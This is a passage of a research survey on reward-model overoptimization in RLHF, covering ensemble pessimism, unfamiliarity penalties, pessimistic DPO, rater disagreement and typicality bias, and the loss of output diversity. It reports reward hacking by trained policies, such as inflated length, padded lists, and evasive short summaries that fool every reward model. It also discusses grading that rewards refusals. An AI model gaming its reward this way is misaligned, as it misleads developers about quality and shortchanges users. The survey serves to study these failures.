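Coste and colleagues tested the three rules with a large reward model as the standard of quality and much smaller ones as overseers. For each prompt, they drew up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the highest combined score. All three rules improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model. The researchers then flipped a quarter of the training labels, because human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, and the improvement grew to as much as 75%. With these noisy labels, the mean eventually selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

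Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance. So in these tests, pessimism with a small KL penalty let the policy change and improve more than a strong KL penalty alone did.

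Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built from different language models were each used to pick the best of 16 outputs, their top choices differed more than half the time.

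The researchers then used best-of-n to select summaries of forum posts and had a larger reward model compare them with the starting policy's summaries. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Selecting by the mean score of five reward models made from the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and using five made from different language models raised it to 90%. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean changed little, and using the minimum score was generally worse.

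Most of the benefit in that study therefore came from averaging, which cancels some of the models' separate errors without favoring cautious answers. Pessimism helped more in Coste and colleagues' test with flipped labels, where the setup ensured that every disagreement between labels was a mistake.

### Tricks that fool every model

Suppose the policy finds an answer C that all ten models score at 3. The variance is zero, so C's effective reward is 3 at every β, and C still ranks above A and B under the minimum rule. If C is a trick, the penalty gives no protection. It may even steer training toward C, because it lowers the reward for tricks that fool only some of the models but not for tricks that fool all of them.

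Eisenstein and colleagues found several tricks of this kind after reinforcement learning against the mean score of five reward models. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After training, roughly half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In each case, the individual reward models had much the same bias as the group.

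One of the shared tricks was to write cautiously. When the researchers rewarded summaries of news articles for factual consistency with the article, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, but it also tells the reader less. The reward models all favored these summaries, so a penalty for disagreement between the models would not have removed them.

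The bias toward length may have come from the preference data, in which people liked slightly longer summaries of forum posts. Every model can learn from these examples that longer is better, and no extremely long summaries in the data correct this. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that groups of models estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a policy's outputs into that region, where all the models confidently extrapolate the same mistake.

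### Penalties for unfamiliar answers

Because agreement can't reveal a shared mistake, some researchers penalize answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, did this for best-of-n. They trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers to school math problems. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike these, so they used its error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracted it from the reward model's score before choosing an answer.

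The table shows the accuracy of answers chosen from 512 candidates per problem, all written by a 3B Llama model. For the middle column, the researchers ignored the reward model's score and chose the most familiar answer.

| Task | Reward score alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Mixed reasoning problems | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

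On school math, accuracy with the reward score alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates grew, so the penalty prevented most of the damage from adding more. In one problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but a wrong answer gave him half as much as David. The answer was long and carefully laid out, and the reward model ranked it first of 1,000. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. A short, correct answer to a different problem rose from 976th to first.

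Yet choosing answers by familiarity alone did nearly as well on school math as combining familiarity with the reward model's score, and it did better on the other tasks. On the mixed reasoning problems, adding the reward model's score cut accuracy in half. The gains there came from choosing typical answers and ignoring a bad overseer, which is different from discounting a good overseer's uncertain scores. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, since Yu and colleagues observe that the penalty favored answers that presented the final number as instructed.

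Choosing typical answers suits problems with one right answer, where an original solution gets no extra credit. Even so, Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for blocking better answers that were only slightly unfamiliar. That method kept the whole distribution of selected answers close to the policy's usual output, whereas theirs adjusts each answer's score separately. Their penalty still grows as answers become more unusual, so a good but highly unusual answer would need a very high reward score to overcome it.

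There are good reasons to distrust reward scores for unfamiliar answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) called an answer unsupported if it contained a word that a model of the reward model's training data predicted would not occur at that point. They compared the policy's answers with the starting model's, using a stronger reward model to determine which was better. The ordinary reward model picked the better answer 75.91% of the time when the policy's answer was supported and 58.10% of the time when it wasn't.

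Their training method gives every unsupported word the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported words unchanged. In theory, it leads to the best policy that uses only supported words. By design, the method excludes any answer that needs an unsupported word, however good that answer is.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tried to make the measure of distance more selective. They trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, then compared its internal representations of answers from before and after reinforcement learning. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's answers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close. A penalty on this distance should therefore spare more good answers than a penalty on unusual wording. But the result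 depends on GPT-4's labels, and an AI judge might mistake an unusual good answer for a hack.

### Lowering the score or learning less from it

Subtracting the variance treats an uncertain answer as a bad one. Banerjee and colleagues recommend dividing by the variance instead, so that an uncertain score has less influence on the policy in either direction.

Suppose two routine answers score 0 and 1, each with a variance of 1, and an unusual answer scores 1.5 with a variance of 4. Subtracting half the variance gives −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The unusual answer ties with the worst one, and training makes both less likely. Banerjee and colleagues' method first calculates an average in which uncertain scores count for less, here 0.61. It then subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by that score's variance. This gives −0.61, 0.39 and 0.22, so training makes the unusual answer slightly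 more likely, but by less than it does the routine answer that scored 1.

They tested both methods by measuring how often the trained policy ended up worse than the starting one, according to a reward model trained on human preferences. Without correction, a 7B Qwen policy ended up worse 28% to 64% of the time, depending on how far it could move from the starting policy. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance barely helped, lowering the range to 27% to 62%. Dividing by the variance lowered it to 5% to 7%. With a smaller policy, dividing helped much less, and sometimes didn't help when the policy could move only a little.

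A stronger penalty can do harm. In simulations with 50 possible answers, subtracting the full variance raised the chance of ending up worse from 16% to 29%. With 1,000 possible answers, it made little difference.

These results suggest that a developer can guard against unreliable scores without pushing the policy away from every uncertain answer. But the simulations assume random errors, and division is no better than subtraction against a trick that all the models score highly. The measure also leaves out how much a policy improves, so a method could do very well on it by making many small, safe improvements and missing a few large ones.

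### Training on preferences without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, added pessimism to this method. They split the preference data into separate parts and trained one policy on each. To combine the policies, they took the lowest probability that any policy assigned to each answer, corrected for differences in scale, and rescaled the results to sum to one.

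Leaving aside the correction, suppose two policies each give a conventional answer a probability of 0.2, while one gives an original answer 0.5 and the other gives it 0.1. If the probabilities are averaged, the original answer is more likely, at 0.3. Under the minimum rule, the conventional answer becomes twice as likely as the original one, because their lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1.

Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while the combined policies kept their gains. At best, the combined policies beat the starting model's answers 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other pessimistic methods. With the 7B models, splitting the data among too many policies lowered quality because each policy had less training data.

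Barla and colleagues also prove that the combined policy will be nearly as good as any rival policy whose answers are common enough in the data. If the rival always gives the same answer to a question, the guarantee depends on 1 divided by that answer's share of the data. This is 10 for an answer that makes up 10% of the data and 1,000 for one that makes up 0.1%. Under the main bound, guaranteeing the same result for the rarer answer takes 100 times as much data. The theorem covers only a limited number of possible prompts and answers, but it suggests that pessimism protects quality much better when good answers are common in the data than when they are rare.

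Conservative training in one stage may also fail to protect a policy in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that learn first from stored data and then from new answers scored by a group of three reward models. It found that keeping a policy closer to its starting point in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second, although this should have made the second stage safer.

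### Disagreements that more data won't settle

If reward models disagree because they have seen too little data, more labels will bring their scores together, but won't make the raters agree with one another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one. An estimate of this share from ten ratings has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so models trained on different small samples could disagree a great deal. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The models will then all predict close to 60%, and a penalty based on their disagreement will nearly vanish even though the raters are as divided as before.

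Differences of opinion do affect the penalty when the scores come from different people, or from models trained on different people's ratings. Suppose the ten scores for answer B are the opinions of ten readers. Eight like it very much and two dislike it, while all ten find A acceptable. At β = 1 the formula picks A, which gives the objections of two readers more weight than the enthusiasm of eight, without correcting anyone's mistake. That might suit a safety notice but not a short story. Coste and colleagues' test can't settle the matter, because they imitated human disagreement by flipping labels at random.

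The same formula can also combine different standards of quality. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained policies on medical questions with checklists of 5 to 17 criteria. They scored each answer on each criterion relative to other answers to the same question, then combined these relative scores with a soft minimum, which is the effective-reward formula with k in place of 1/β. The variance here measures how unevenly an answer meets the criteria, which can be high even when no one is unsure about the scores, as when an answer is clearly accurate but badly organized.

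The table shows their average results for a 14B policy over five training runs, as scores on a medical benchmark where higher is better.

| How the reward combined the criteria | Best score during training | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the criteria | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Strict minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

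The soft minimum's main advantage was that quality fell less late in training. Its best score was only slightly higher than that of the single overall grade, which needs no formula. In one run with a 7B policy, the soft minimum improved accuracy and completeness but worsened communication and instruction following. A developer may want that trade in medicine, where a serious omission can hurt someone.

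Pessimism can also give an unreliable overseer more influence. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's verdicts with random noise, the soft minimum gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, and the strict minimum gave it 2.10 times. The same could happen in a group of reward models, where the minimum rule can reject a good answer because the worst model gave it a low score.

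### Good answers that the penalty removes

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to summarize forum posts and penalized uncertain rewards by subtracting the standard deviation of five reward models' scores. With the penalty, quality as measured by a larger reward model no longer declined late in training, but the five models' own average score rose less than it did without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have limited how far the policy explored unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad, and acknowledge that it may be too conservative about good outputs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

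One of their measurements makes this more plausible. With an ordinary group of reward models, uncertainty rose quickly while the policy was still fairly close to its starting point, which made it hard to distinguish good answers from those of a policy that had trained for too long. A strong uncertainty penalty would have lowered the scores of both. When the researchers trained the reward models to differ from one another, uncertainty rose more gradually, so a more diverse group could reduce the loss.

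The main results of these studies show whether quality rose or fell overall, but not how many good answers the penalty removed, so they can hide large losses. In Yu and colleagues' test on school math, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, a net gain of 96 correct answers per 1,000 questions. The penalty could have corrected 96 wrong choices and replaced no right ones, or corrected 196 and replaced 100 right choices with wrong ones. Anyone with the answer key and both sets of choices could find out by counting the questions on which the reward model chose a right answer without the penalty and a wrong one with it.

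A developer without an answer key could have a better overseer judge the disputed answers. Hahami and colleagues mention a method by Xu and colleagues (2026) that sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge. Answer B would then get a second reading instead of an automatic deduction, and by recording many such readings, the developer could see how often the eight models had been right.

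## Does selecting for easy verdicts make answers bland?

An overseer who favors easy verdicts may remove good but unusual answers along with bad ones, leaving bland answers. AI models write less varied text after the training that turns them into assistants. Raters who like familiar text probably cause some of this, but in one well-documented family of models, most of the variety disappeared before any training on preferences.

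### What counts as bland

"Bland" can describe at least four changes, and each needs its own measurement.

| Change | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Answers to the same request are more alike | Draw several answers and compare their meanings |
| Wording is more predictable | Have another model estimate how probable each word was |
| The model hedges or refuses more often | Count the answers that do so |
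| Fewer answers divide opinion | Compare how widely people's ratings of each answer vary |

These changes don't always occur together. A model that gives the same confident guess every time has no variety, but it doesn't hedge. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They compared 16 answers to each prompt. In stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who measured only wording would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

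Characters' names are easier to count than meanings. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, and many of the models kept reusing names like Elara and Elias. On average, two characters picked at random from a model's ordinary stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. When given a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead.

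### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful. If raters show this bias when they compare answers, a reward model will learn it too.

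The researchers measure how typical an answer is by its probability under the base model, p. They assume that the score is

true quality + α × log p

where α is the strength of the bias. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), and the α term contributes p^(α/β) to this. Apart from rescaling, the new probability is therefore

p^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

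Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the base model is three times as likely to tell the first. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6, so training turns the 3-to-1 ratio into 3⁶ to 1, or 729 to 1. The chance of the model telling the second joke falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 730. The second joke would have to be better by 0.66 points of true quality to be equally likely after training, compared with 0.11 points without the bias.

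To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher rating. In four other preference datasets, some of which used AI raters, the preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

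This is good evidence that ratings and typicality go together, but it doesn't support a ratio of 729 to 1 for long answers. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for two answers of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is about 0.003 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, training would then change a probability ratio of 3 to 1 between the answers into about 3.1 to 1. Long answers usually differ in probability by much more than 3 to 1. If their average log-probabilities differ by 0.1 per token, the bias multiplies the odds in favor of the more typical answer by about 1.8. That would still reduce variety, but by much less than a ratio of 729 to 1 implies.

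The estimate also equates true quality with correctness. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. Part of α could then be a reasonable preference for better writing.

Training doesn't seem to erase the less typical answers completely. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, the creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. By their measure, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The method works better with more capable models. But most users will still see only the default answer.

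### Do AI judges acquire the same taste?

If training on preferences also made AI judges rate familiar text higher, the problem could get worse with each generation of models, because a judge that favors conventional writing would train a more conventional writer, which might then become the next judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. They had a copy from each stage of training write short stories and judge stories written by the other family.

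The trained models wrote more predictable stories. When scored with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their own base model's stories, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. Nearly all of this change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The preference training that followed did not add to it.

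The trained models hardly changed as judges. Each judge chose the better story in each of 200 pairs. In the main analysis, no trained judge favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did. Because there were only ten writing prompts, the true increase could be larger, up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

These results make a worsening cycle less likely, at least for small models, but they don't refute the typicality bias. The *Verbalized Sampling* estimate concerns people's ratings, and a judge can be biased before training. The untrained OLMo-2 judge favored predictable stories by about 2.6 points on an average pair. A constant preference of that size would still reward familiar writing at every step of a policy's training. The Zephyr judges showed no such preference.

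Each pair also compared stories from two different stages of training, so Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for writing by more or less trained models. They tried to make fairer pairs by using a single model to write stories that differed only in predictability, but the less predictable stories were often incoherent. When they made the model choose words more randomly, it wrote a story that described a river on a map and then included a question about how the river could be missing from that map. The two researchers compared eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs, and also found it more creative in six.

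Eight pairs are too few to establish much, but they support the suspicion that some of the typicality bias is a justified preference for text that makes sense. They also show that a developer can't restore originality just by rewarding improbable text.

Asking a judge to reward creativity may not work either. Both base models nearly always chose an intact story over the same words in random order, whether asked which was better or which was more creative. After training, every judge could still pick the intact story as better, but none reliably picked it as more creative. One Zephyr judge chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. A policy trained on that judge's creativity verdicts would produce nonsense instead of bland stories.

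### Filtering out disagreement

Dropping disputed examples before training a reward model makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Zhang) tested that assumption on two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes of disagreement. The main causes appear below, and a single disagreement could have more than one.

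| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

Raters may overlook mistakes in an answer or weigh them differently, but mistakes played a part in at most a quarter of the disagreements. Most of the others reflected differences in what people wanted from an answer. Yet the original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. It had about 10,000 samples, while the full set has about 12,000 pairs.

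For questions of taste, filtering for rater agreement probably removes the most useful examples. Suppose five people rate two stories from 1 to 5. They all give the conventional story a 3, while the strange one gets three 5s and two 1s. The strange story has the higher average, 3.4, and most raters prefer it, but the filter would discard the pair. In the remaining pairs, one story is more likely to be plainly broken. A reward model trained on those pairs can learn to reject broken stories, but it learns little about when a strange one is worth the risk.

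Repeated filtering can eliminate a minority style. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a simple model that repeatedly learns from its own samples, filtered to keep those close to a reference set. When each round used 100 or 300 samples and replaced the old data, the smaller group in the data disappeared. When each round added new samples to the old ones instead, the smaller group shrank but survived. The simulations used simple mathematical distributions, so they don't show how quickly this would happen to a language model.

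The direction of the effect is harder to predict for refusals. One MultiPref prompt asked how to design a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused and the other engaged with the idea, and raters disagreed about which was better. If a developer drops such pairs, the reward model is trained mostly on requests that nearly everyone would refuse or nearly everyone would answer. It then has to extrapolate to the rest, and the policy could refuse too much or too little. HelpSteer2 contains few disagreements about refusals, so filtering it would affect style and taste much more than refusals.

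Keeping the disputed pairs isn't enough to solve the problem. *Diverging Preferences* compared reward models trained on every rater's vote with models trained on the majority vote. Both kinds strongly favored one answer on disputed pairs, much as they did when raters agreed. A wide score margin is therefore weak evidence that people agree, and a policy trained on these scores will tend to learn one side's taste. Its answers may be less varied but not necessarily inoffensive, because the other side may dislike all of them.

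The researchers could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones considerably better with a reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. A developer could use such a model to offer different styles to different users. But the model would also make it easier to penalize every answer that divides opinion, which would make answers blander.

None of this measures how filtering changes a finished policy. To find out, researchers could train one reward model on unanimous pairs and another on an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, then train a policy against each reward model. If readers gave the second policy's stories more of both the highest and the lowest ratings, filtering would have made the first policy blander.

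### When caution pays and when guessing does

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. The safe choice for the model is whichever scores higher under the grading method, and that may be the worse choice for the user.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, guessing is at least as good as admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. A model asked for a stranger's birthday should name a date, because it has about one chance in 365 of scoring a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

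They propose telling the model how confident it needs to be and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing then pays only when the chance of being right is greater than t. This is the average score for guessing:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
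|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The penalty discourages confident guesses only if the grader notices mistakes, so an overseer who is easy to convince still encourages them. Suppose an AI judge accepts every right answer and 54% of wrong ones, the false positive rate that Wang's best judge reached against the larger policy. With a penalty of 9, the policy would gain by guessing whenever it was more than about 78% sure, instead of 90%. If the judge accepted 90% of wrong answers, the policy would gain by guessing even when it was almost certainly wrong.

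Some overseers also dislike caution itself. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in AI judges. When a user asked for a summary but forgot to include the text, the judges tended to prefer an invented summary to a reply that pointed out the problem. They also tended to prefer answers about familiar facts and sayings to answers that did exactly what the user had asked. Those judges are now old, but in both cases they tended to prefer a wrong answer that was familiar or looked complete.

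Grading that only penalizes faults favors bland answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error. Similarly, if a checklist for medical answers only requires that they not invent a source, recommend a dangerous dose or insult the patient, then "I can't help with that" gets full marks. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a milder version of this when a policy they rewarded for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

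*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to remove such criteria before training. The system writes a checklist, then has an AI model remove any criterion that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. It also tests each criterion on answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops any that the weaker model's answers meet clearly more often. Training on the resulting checklists produced better medical answers than training on those from the best rival method. But the researchers changed several parts of the process at once, so the result doesn't show how much removing weak criteria contributed.

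The checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had the opposite problem, because they mostly rewarded answers for including things. A checklist needs both kinds of criteria, and the balance between them affects whether a policy becomes evasive or long-winded.

For questions with a definite answer, current models seem to guess more than they hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones, so a hedge is only a weak warning. When questions left out necessary information, the models often asked for clarification, but only 5.7% of the answers they did give mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The study didn't compare models before and after training, so it can't show whether easily convinced overseers caused this tendency to guess. It suggests that excessive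 hedging isn't the main problem with factual answers.

### How much of the lost variety comes from ease of judging?

Across 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage of training changed the average difference in meaning between Olmo 3's answers. The figures below are percentages of the base model's average difference.

| Stage | Reasoning model | Instruction model |
|---|---|---|
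| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The largest losses of variety came from imitation, when no overseer was scoring the model's answers. The reasoning model learned from the answers of two other models, while the instruction model had more varied sources. The two models ended with similar variety but lost it at different stages.

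Other experiments confirm that imitation alone can narrow a model. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that the more closely a model fitted its example answers, the less varied its stories became, and that training on more examples made this worse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research that traced one model's cliché, writing about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its training data.

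Imitation doesn't always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared how much a model's answers to the same question varied with how much people's answers did. On opinion surveys, three of four models were too uniform, and their answers matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, some models were too uniform and others too varied. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they had started above or below it.

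We should expect both this result and the seemingly contrary finding that more examples reduce variety if a model gradually takes on the variety of its training data. Narrow examples make it narrower, and varied ones can make it more varied. Skobelev and colleagues note that their result doesn't extend to training on preferences, where a bias in the ratings would persist however much data the developer collected.

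Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which developers want training to remove. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety came from losing wrong answers and how much came from narrowing among right ones, using six tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among right answers accounted for less than 10% of the drop on one set of programming problems, 38% on another, 57% to 64% in math, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

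Answers can get better even when they really do become less varied. In one test of creative writing, the 16 stories a model wrote for each prompt were as varied as about 7 completely different stories before training and fewer than 3 afterward. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. If the judge is right, a trained model is probably the better choice for someone who wants one story, but it may not be for someone who wants many different ones.

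Variety also matters when a developer can choose among several attempts. On one programming test, the reasoning model solved 87.7% of problems at the first attempt and the instruction model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts at each problem, the reasoning model solved 95.7% and the instruction model 98.2%. Best-of-n selection needs candidates that differ, so training that makes answers more alike can reduce its benefit.

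Some narrowing has no obvious connection with quality. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. The paper traces this to training in following instructions. No option was better or easier to judge than the others, so overseers' preference for easy verdicts probably doesn't explain the result.

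For Olmo 3, these figures give a rough upper limit on how much variety the model lost directly to selection by overseers. In the instruction model, training on preferred and rejected answers accounts for 23 of the 66 points lost, or about a third. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, brings the total to 28 points, or about 42%. In the reasoning model, the two stages together made almost no difference to variety. Ease of judging can explain only part of the 28 points, because the preference training algorithm can itself reduce variety.

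The indirect effect could be larger. Many of the example answers came from models such as GPT-4, which had already been trained on human preferences. If raters' taste for familiar text had narrowed those models' output, Olmo 3 would have picked up some of that narrowing by imitating them, and it would appear in the table as an effect of imitation.
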